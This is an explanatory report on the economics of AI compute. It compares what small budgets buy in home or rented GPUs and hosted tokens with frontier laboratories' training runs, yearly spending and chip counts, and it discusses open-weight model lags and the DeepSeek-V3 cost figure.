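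The uncompressed model was 64 GB, too big for any single gaming card, so an ordinary home computer could not have joined without compressing it. Prime Intellect went back to centralised training for INTELLECT-3, a larger project that also fine-tuned an existing model.

### What a group without money can do

Suppose eight friends each own an RTX 5090 and train a 2-billion-parameter model together for a year. Their cards would perform about 1.8×10^22 FLOP, of which about 1.0×10^22 would be useful after the time lost to exchanges and the 1.5-fold DiLoCo penalty. Renting that much useful compute would cost $22,000, while the friends would pay about $6,900 for electricity. Pooling makes sense only if they already own the cards, because eight new ones cost nearly $53,000 in November 2026.

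The result would be a small model trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the Tsinghua group used for Puro-2B. Because of the DiLoCo penalty, it would be only as good as a model trained the ordinary way on around 860 billion. A larger model would not fit on their cards unless they split it between houses, as Pluralis does. Pluralis has published its code, but its run also depended on 44 reliable machines of its own and staff to monitor them.

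Volunteers have helped with smaller runs. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a volunteer project that finished a training run in 22 days on consumer hardware. The same run would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s (an older Nvidia data-centre chip). The hobby project CrowdGPT released an untrained model of about 657 million parameters so that volunteers could train it together (CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*). A run like Covenant-72B needs participants willing to spend about $50 an hour, and few would do that without being paid.

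An unpaid group would probably get more from its cards by using them for reinforcement learning on a small open-weight model. Each card could hold the whole model and work at its own pace. If someone switched off their computer, the group would lose only a few unfinished answers.

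## How much can a small budget do with models that already exist?

Most private buyers get far more out of running an existing model than training one. They can download an open-weight model and run it on their own GPU or a rented one, or they can pay a company for each token of input and output. Paying per token gives access to the strongest public models for a few dollars. A home GPU can only run weaker models, but it can generate billions of tokens a year.

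### How fast one card can generate text

A GPU runs a model at full speed only if all the parameters fit in its memory. People therefore usually quantise the models they run at home, which means rounding each parameter to fewer bits. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB in 16-bit format but only about 16 GB at 4 bits. (Actual files are a little larger, because they keep some parameters at higher precision.)

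The GPU has to read those 16 GB for every token it generates. An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB per second, so for one user it can manage at most:

1,792 ÷ 16 = 112 tokens per second

The conversation takes up memory too. A model stores intermediate results for every token so far in a KV cache and reads them again for each new token. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, the cache takes about 0.26 MB per token in 16-bit format. After 32,000 tokens it reaches 8.4 GB, and the limit falls to 73 tokens per second.

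Batching increases the card's total output. Sixteen requests of 2,000 tokens each need the same 8.4 GB of cache as one conversation of 32,000 tokens, so the card still completes 73 steps per second. But each step produces sixteen tokens instead of one, for a total of about 1,170 tokens per second.

Measured gains from batching can be much smaller. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports on tests of Qwen3.8-27B, a popular open-weight model, on desktop machines. The fastest machine for a single user generated 19.8 tokens per second. With eight requests at once, the best machine generated only 40 tokens per second in total.

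Mixture-of-experts models are faster because the GPU reads only the active parameters. Inkling 2 Mini has 26 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. It generates around 200 tokens per second on two RTX 3090s, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026). One 3090 could generate at most 58 tokens per second with the 32-billion-parameter model above. Some newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B, can exceed the simple limit by predicting several tokens ahead and checking the predictions in one step.

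More aggressive rounding also speeds a model up but somewhat reduces its quality. Bonsai 2 27B is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that allows each parameter only three possible values, which shrinks the file to 7.2 GB. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, found that it ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version on an RTX 3090. But in a test of sorting requests, it got only 12 of 47 cases right, while the 4-bit version got 19. All of the loss came from one field of the answer, so other tasks may not show a similar drop.

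### Models that don't fit on one card

Software can keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower than the graphics card's memory. A typical desktop reads its ordinary memory at about 90 GB per second. If half of the 16 GB model were there, the RTX 5090's limit would fall from 112 tokens per second to about 11.

Mixture-of-experts models are less affected, since each token uses only a small part of the model. Bartlett (2026), in *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up*, ran a 177-billion-parameter model at 8.7 tokens per second on a machine with 32 GB of ordinary memory, even though it had to fetch some parameters from disk for every token. The software's default settings left 19 GB of the RTX 3090's memory empty, so a much cheaper RTX 3060 was just as fast. Changing one setting made the model 34% to 40% faster.

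When a huge model is reported to run on a single card, most of it is usually held in ordinary memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test in which Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090. The card has 24 GB of memory and the model needs at least 374 GB at 4 bits, so nearly all of it was in ordinary memory. That much memory was very expensive in late 2026.

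The largest open-weight models need servers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Amazon's Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, as the best American open-weight model. The table shows how much memory the parameters alone take at 4 bits each, and the rental cost at the reference rate of $3 per H100-hour.

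| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Practical hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | One 24 GB gaming card | n/a |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 374 GB | A 512 GB Mac Studio or 8 H100s | $24 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 8 H100s | $24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 24 H100s in three servers | $72 |

A single server with eight B300s, which have 288 GB each, could also hold Kimi K3. Renting one would cost about $87 an hour at the late-November price. Holding the model on RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards would take at least 15 cards, which would cost about $240,000 to buy.

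### Three ways to spend $1,000 or $10,000

A $1,000 budget was too small for a used RTX 3090 in late 2026. *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) found a median price of $1,580 in 226 eBay sales. Someone who already had a computer could instead have bought a 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, which has room for Bonsai 2 27B, for $730 at August's price and spent the rest on a year's electricity.

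$10,000 pays for an RTX 5090, the rest of the computer and a year's electricity. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) describes 24 GB of memory as workable for running Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, and the 5090's 32 GB as comfortable. An RTX 3090 can run Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which has 74 billion parameters, at about 90 tokens per second. At that speed the card can read no more than about 10 GB per token, so the model must use only some of its parameters for each token.

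According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its newest model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much.

The table compares output tokens. The figures for home and rented GPUs are upper limits from the bandwidth calculation and assume requests of about 2,000 tokens. Real software might reach half of those limits. The hosted figures leave out the charge for input.

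| Option | Model | Output for $1,000 | Output for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card at home, running nonstop for a year | Bonsai 2 27B ($1,000) or Qwen3.8-27B ($10,000) | 2 billion for one user | 3.5 billion for one user, 37 billion with 16 requests at a time |
| Rented H100s | A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 250 million for one user, 5 billion with 64 requests at a time | 2.5 billion for one user, 52 billion with 64 requests at a time |
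| Hosted model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Hosted model | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 million | 500 million |

Generating a million tokens on a rented H100 costs about $4 if it handles one request at a time and 19 cents if it handles 64 at once. Hosted models are affordable because providers can fill their machines with requests from thousands of customers. One person can fill a machine only with work that splits into many pieces, such as summarising a large archive. Reading tokens costs even less than generating them. At 40% utilisation, $1,000 of H100 time lets a 32-billion-parameter model read about 7 billion tokens, while the same sum buys 500 million tokens of input to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

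The hosted tokens come from much stronger models, however. Rented GPUs can also run large open-weight models, but only briefly on a small budget. $1,000 rents enough H100s to run Kimi K3 for 14 hours, and $10,000 rents them for almost six days. The best closed models are available only through hosted access.

Paying per token is clearly the better deal for a person who wants the best answers and generates a moderate amount of text. The $10,000 home machine costs about $9,200 in its first year, including electricity. The same money would buy about 1.6 million output tokens a day from Kimi K3.1 Pro, assuming three input tokens for each output token. The 5090 would need four hours a day to generate that much for one user, and the text would come from a weaker model.

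People also run models locally for reasons other than cost. In *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models*, McNulty and Copeland (2026) explain that their software consultancy built a workstation with two high-end GPUs to keep clients' code and data on its own network and to depend less on other companies' policies. Some of its clients don't allow cloud AI at all. McNulty and Copeland warn that setting up and maintaining the system takes time and won't suit everyone.

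### How far single-card models trail the frontier

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a top gaming card could run models as good as the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It used four measures: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) and LMArena (ratings from people comparing pairs of answers). The table, taken from its data, shows the best single-card models of July 2025 were close to OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, on all four.

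| Measure | Best single-card model, July 2025 | Score | o1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 74 | 75 |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 82 | 84 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | 53 | 52 |
| LMArena | Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507 | 1,382 | 1,398 |

Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. Inkling 2 Mini may be an example. It beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks, but Botmonster Tech reports that the first independent test of real coding work ranked it lower because it read the code but never edited a file.

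A small model can also store fewer facts, which is probably why VibeThinker did so much worse on broad scientific knowledge than on mathematics. A lag of 6 to 12 months on a few tests therefore doesn't mean a home user has everything frontier models offered a year ago.

### How far the best open-weight models trail

Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. The difference was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

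Raschka's comparison is newer and uses a different index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind. Raschka compares only public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). That put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in October, although some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

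These figures can all be right because they measure different things, partly at different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Closed laboratories also kept releasing models. In October, Kimi scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 3 points below the leader. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

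The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Training on public test questions, or very similar material, would explain the difference. The estimated lag for a single model also depends on which closed model it is matched with. SemiAnalysis rates DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, almost level with GPT-4o, which was seven months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* instead matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, a lag of 9.8 months.

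Long tasks also seem to widen the gap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026. On short cybersecurity tasks, the model did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model must plan and carry out many steps, it was almost seven months behind. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks.

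The pattern looks similar outside cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. The three- and four-month figures are therefore best read as lags on standard benchmarks, and six months or more is a safer guess for long or unfamiliar tasks.

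### Cheaper answers and larger bills

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the prices of AI models from April 2024 to October 2025. They multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but use many more of them. They then fitted this equation:

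log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

β₂ gives the change in price over time for models with equal performance. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 would cost $100 to $200 a year later, with no loss of quality.

Prices fell much faster for strong models. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The evidence is weakest for software engineering, where the estimate is based on 21 prices and the data are consistent with no fall.

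Part of the decline came from competition and cheaper hardware. To limit the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell at close to cost. They then adjusted for falling hardware prices, which left an improvement of about threefold a year from better algorithms. Their data end before GPU rents rose in 2026, so hardware may no longer be lowering token prices, although those prices kept falling that year.

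Spending on hard tasks hasn't fallen in the same way. In that data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning. Running some models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, cost thousands of dollars. Users could have paid less for last year's performance, but many paid for better results.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human input, for about $1,000 each. The model worked offline from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The same approach failed on Chrome. An attack like those on Firefox once needed an expert's time, but now costs little enough to fit the smallest budget in this reference.

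### Running many agents at once

Agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, read far more text than they write because they reread their earlier work at each step of a task. Providers usually charge much less for text the model has recently read, so the output prices above overstate the cost of long runs.

AISI's network attacks give a better idea of what a small budget can do. Each run used up to 100 million tokens, and the table shows how many runs each budget would buy at the advertised prices.

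| Model | Cost of one 100-million-token run | Runs for $1,000 | Runs for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | 11 | 117 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 21 | 217 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 | 8,400 |

With $10,000, one person could therefore run hundreds of capable agents or thousands of cheap ones, each on a task that might take a human expert many hours. If prices fell another 5- to 10-fold, the same budget would pay for 5 to 10 times as many agents of the same skill.

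Agents are harder to run in large numbers at home, because a long history takes up a lot of memory. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B needs 8.4 GB for its cache when its history is 32,000 tokens long. An RTX 5090 has room for only one such agent beside the 4-bit model, and an H100 has room for seven. Those seven would generate about 310 tokens per second in total, at $2.65 per million tokens, which is 14 times the cost with short requests.

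Newer designs reduce this problem. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt fits on a 24 GB card with room for 128,000 tokens of context. Bartlett measured 82 tokens per second after 100,000 tokens, hardly slower than at the start. The model's cache must be a small fraction of the size of Qwen2.5-32B's.

More agents don't always make up for a weaker model. They help when a task splits into independent parts, or when someone can easily check many attempts and keep the one that works. In AISI's 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If every copy of a model gets stuck at the same step, running 200 of them costs more and gets no further. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost a fraction as much per run but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for this work.

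## How large is the gap to frontier laboratories?

The gap is much smaller for a single training run than for a laboratory's total compute. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $210 million at the reference rate, or 210 times a $1 million budget. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that. But by the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was spending about 40,000 times the $1 million budget a year on compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 46,000 times as much computing power as $1 million can rent for a year.

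### One training run

Frontier laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many of the models took considerably less, and the total includes reinforcement learning, according to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

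Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needs (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). He also said that Anthropic would lose some of its competitive advantage by publishing the figure. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had a reason to look efficient but also a strong legal reason not to misstate the number.

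A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. A budget of $1 million is enough to rent 154 H100s for 90 days, and that many would need 52 years to finish the run. The $10 million budget would pay for about a twentieth of it.

Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, and "most" could exclude the strongest ones. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, suggests that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26. It is unclear whether the totals include compute used to make synthetic training data or to train a larger model that then taught a smaller one. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* notes that regulators' counts often miss this kind of compute. Initial training on text made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the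 EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on other methods.

The table compares the disclosure with other large runs. The GPT-4 and Grok 4 figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the Llama 3.1 405B figure comes from the parameter formula. The Claude Mythos 5 figure is a guess from *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, which was written before the disclosure.

| Model | Training FLOP | Cost at the reference rate | Multiple of $1 million |
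|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10^25 | $42 million | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8×10^25 | $80 million | 80 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | $1.1 billion | 1,050 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | under $210 million | under 210 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026), outside guess | 1.3×10^27 | $2.7 billion | 2,700 |

Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore took less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, which xAI released a year earlier.

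Past trends suggested much larger runs. Epoch AI found that compute in frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, though it had little data on closed models after early 2025. Two years of that growth from Llama 3.1 405B would give 6×10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. The trend describes the largest runs, so a few very large Claude models could still be on it while most are far below it.

The guess for Mythos 5 may also be too high. After the disclosure, Nesov halved his estimate for the Opus 4 models, from the compute of about 50,000 H100s to that of 25,000. For now, a factor of 210 is a reasonable upper limit for the gap between the compute $1 million buys and the compute used for a typical new Claude model. The gap to the largest run of 2026 could be more than ten times as large.

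### A year of spending

*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold.

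The earlier years in the table below are reported cloud spending, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 as a multiple of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | $50 billion planned | 50,000 |
| Anthropic | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $40 billion a year at the third-quarter pace | 40,000 |

Anthropic's total for 2026 will be lower than $40 billion, because its spending rose steeply during the year. It spent $8.9 billion in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), so the total for nine months was about $19 billion. That is still tens of thousands of times a $1 million budget. The two companies would each spend 4,000 to 5,000 times as much as a funded team with $10 million a year.

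Part of the increase came from higher prices. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts, according to its share prospectus, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site. If Colossus 1 accounted for the whole price, an H100-equivalent would cost $5.70 an hour, nearly twice the reference rate. The actual rate is lower by an unknown amount because the price also covers the second site.

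A company spending billions can pay more per hour than a hobbyist when it needs chips quickly. Its purchases also affect what the hobbyist pays. In May 2026, Epoch AI named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of the tight supply and of that year's roughly 30% rise in GPU rental prices.

Some companies with competitive models spend much less. Epoch AI compiled the accounts of two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, from their share listings. Z.ai spent $192 million on compute in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent $180 million in the first nine months. At those rates, Z.ai would spend about $380 million a year and MiniMax $240 million. Anthropic spent about 18 times as much as Z.ai in 2025, yet in October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was only six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Both Chinese companies still spend hundreds of times as much as a group with a $1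 million budget.

### Chips in use

Chip prices vary by contract and by kind of chip, so a laboratory's spending doesn't show how many chips it has. Epoch AI therefore estimates each laboratory's computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's advertised 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100s.

The estimates below, for the end of 2025, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides each estimate by 38, the number of H100s that $1 million rents for a year at the reference rate.

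| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Multiple of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 46,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 42,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 31,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 26,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 16,000 |

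It would take more than 8 million RTX 5090s to match OpenAI's total.

The OpenAI figure has the best support. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. To get the figure, Epoch AI assumes that the mix of Nvidia chips in each year's new capacity roughly matched Nvidia's sales, then divides the power by the amount each type of chip needs in a server. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's cloud spending and typical rental prices, is very close at 1.64 million.

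Epoch AI had less evidence about Anthropic's compute. Its main source is an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, although Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less by using Amazon's and Google's chips. One Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic already had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s, so a total of over a million for Anthropic is plausible.

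It is hard to decide which chips to count for Google DeepMind and Meta. Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google rents many to other companies, including Anthropic.

These figures were almost a year old by December 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would give each about four times as much computing power as a year earlier. OpenAI would then have around 7 million H100-equivalents, more than 180,000 times what $1 million can rent.

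### Why one run is such a small part of the bill

At the reference rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about as much as Anthropic spent on compute every two days in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the rest of its compute spending goes to research and serving customers.

In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training (60% of the total) and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, according to Epoch AI's compilation of press reports. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two that year. Most of the research budget goes to experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. Final training runs took about 10% of it at OpenAI in 2024.

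The table applies these shares to Anthropic's spending in late 2026, to show roughly how a gap of 40,000 shrinks to one of 210.

| Part of the compute bill | Amount | Multiple of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at the third-quarter pace | $40 billion a year | 40,000 |
| Research and training, if still 60% | $24 billion | 24,000 |
| Final training runs, if 10% of that | $2.4 billion | 2,400 |
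| One run of 10^26 FLOP | $210 million | 210 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic could pay for about 11 such runs a year. The real shares have probably changed. Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, so serving customers may now take more than 40% of its compute.

The figure of 210 also assumes that a small team spends its whole $1 million on one successful run. If the team spends only 10% to 40% of the money on the final run, as is likely when it is developing something new, the gap is 500- to 2,100-fold.

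The chip ratios also differ from the spending ratios. OpenAI spent 16,300 times as much in 2025 as a buyer with $1 million, but ended the year with 46,000 times as many H100-equivalents as that buyer could rent. One reason is that its fleet grew more than fourfold during the year, so the December count is well above the average. If growth was steady, OpenAI used about 900,000 H100-equivalents on average and paid around $2 an hour for each, a third less than the reference rate. Long contracts and newer chips probably each explain some of that discount. Newer chips can do more arithmetic per dollar in a large contract, though not at the prices small customers paid in late 2026.

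### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known case of people mistaking the cost of a final training run for a full budget involves DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its technical report gave a training cost of $5.576 million. Many people compared that figure with the billions American laboratories were spending and concluded that DeepSeek had built a leading model for a tiny fraction of the usual cost. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

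DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 each. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek stated that the resulting figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of serving users.

DeepSeek-V3's reported training time of 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours is credible. The model activates 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the parameter formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Completing that in the reported time requires about 33% of the H800's 16-bit peak. This is an ordinary utilization rate, and DeepSeek made it easier to reach by doing much of the arithmetic in 8-bit format. At the reference rate of $3 per GPU-hour, the training would cost $8.4 million.

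But DeepSeek needed far more than $5.6 million to get to that run. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Those servers could train and run many models over several years, so DeepSeek-V3 accounts for only part of that cost. The cost of developing V3 is somewhere between the two figures, and DeepSeek hasn't published enough to narrow it down.

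The $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run should be compared with the cost of another company's final run. Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, took about 12 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, and a Claude model at the 10^26 FLOP limit would have taken 30 times as much. These differences are large, but far smaller than the thousandfold gap between the cost of DeepSeek's final run and an American laboratory's yearly spending.

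People could easily make the same mistake with Anthropic's disclosure. Dividing 10^26 FLOP by the reference rate gives $210 million, which is the cost of repeating a training run for someone who already has the method, data and software. An outsider would have none of those, and most of Anthropic's research spending went toward producing them.

### Which comparison to use

The size of a single training run is the right measure of whether a small group could train a model of a given strength. A 10^26 FLOP run takes at most 21 times the compute that a group with $10 million can buy, and a few years of better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for the same result by that much. Anthropic's yearly spending is about 4,000 times the group's budget, and better algorithms won't close that gap because Anthropic benefits from them too.

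Research spending is a better guide to who will discover the next method. A laboratory with $24 billion for research and training can test thousands of ideas, each at a scale that would use up a small team's budget. A small team can have a good idea that the laboratory missed, but it can seldom afford to test it in a large model. Published research and open-weight models reduce this disadvantage, as long as the leading companies or their close followers keep releasing them.

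Chips in use are the best measure of how much AI work an organisation can do at once. $1 million rents 38 H100s for a year, enough to hold one copy of Kimi K3, which needs 24. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have held roughly 70,000 copies of a model that size. This capacity also speeds up research, because laboratories increasingly use their own models to do it. An October 2026 data summary in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

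These gaps matter little to people who don't need a frontier model. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026) argues that estimates for the largest models distort the debate, because most AI in medicine, manufacturing and science does one narrower job. The models it examined cost from a few thousand dollars to a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Hugging Face benefits when companies build their own models, but its range is consistent with the costs that independent teams have reported for small training runs.

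### Has the gap widened since 2024?

The gap has widened on every measure, but by very different amounts. The table uses a budget of $1 million and the reference rate throughout. It uses Llama 3.1 405B as a typical leading model in 2024 because Meta published enough detail to calculate the model's compute.

| Measure | Multiple of $1 million, 2024 | Latest multiple | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, typical leading model | 80 | under 210 (2026) | less than 2.6-fold |
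| Largest run with an Epoch AI estimate here | 80 | 1,050 (2025) | 13-fold |
| OpenAI's yearly spending | 6,800 | 50,000 (2026, planned) | 7-fold |
| Anthropic's yearly spending | 2,500 | 40,000 (third quarter of 2026, annualised) | 16-fold |
| OpenAI's chips | 10,000 (end of year) | 46,000 (end of 2025) | 4.5-fold in one year |
| Anthropic's chips | 5,500 (end of year) | 31,000 (end of 2025) | 5.7-fold in one year |

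H100 rental prices fell over the same period, so a small buyer could get about 30% more GPU-hours for $1 million. After accounting for that, the gap for a typical leading model went from about 100-fold to at most 210-fold. It may hardly have grown, since many of the Claude models took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP.

So laboratories increased their total compute much faster than the size of a typical final run. Some of the extra compute went to experiments and reinforcement learning research, and much of it went to serving customers. The largest runs could soon grow again. Nesov expects Anthropic to start a run of about 1.5×10^27 FLOP in January 2027, after a delay. That run would cost $3.2 billion at the reference rate.

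Spending will probably keep rising for a while. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases over the next two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company expects to replace expensive short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity in its own dedicated data centres. If that works, each dollar it spends will buy more compute than in 2026.

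But the number of chips can't quadruple every year for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the industry can make chips and build data centres. Small customers would also have difficulty in those years, because the two companies would be taking most of the supply.

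## Do better algorithms bring frontier training within a small budget?

A group with $1 million could probably train a model as capable as a typical 2026 Claude model within two to five years, if training methods keep improving at the rates researchers have measured and the improvements become public. Frontier laboratories would use the same improvements on much larger training runs, so by then the group would be matching a model several years old.

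### What the estimates measure

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If an old method takes 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and a new one takes 10^23, efficiency has improved tenfold. Gains from better training data count too, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

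The cleanest way to measure one improvement is to train two models, one with it and one without, and compare the compute each needs to reach the same performance. This gets expensive for large models, so researchers who want the overall rate of improvement usually look among models that companies have already released for later ones that match an earlier one with less compute.

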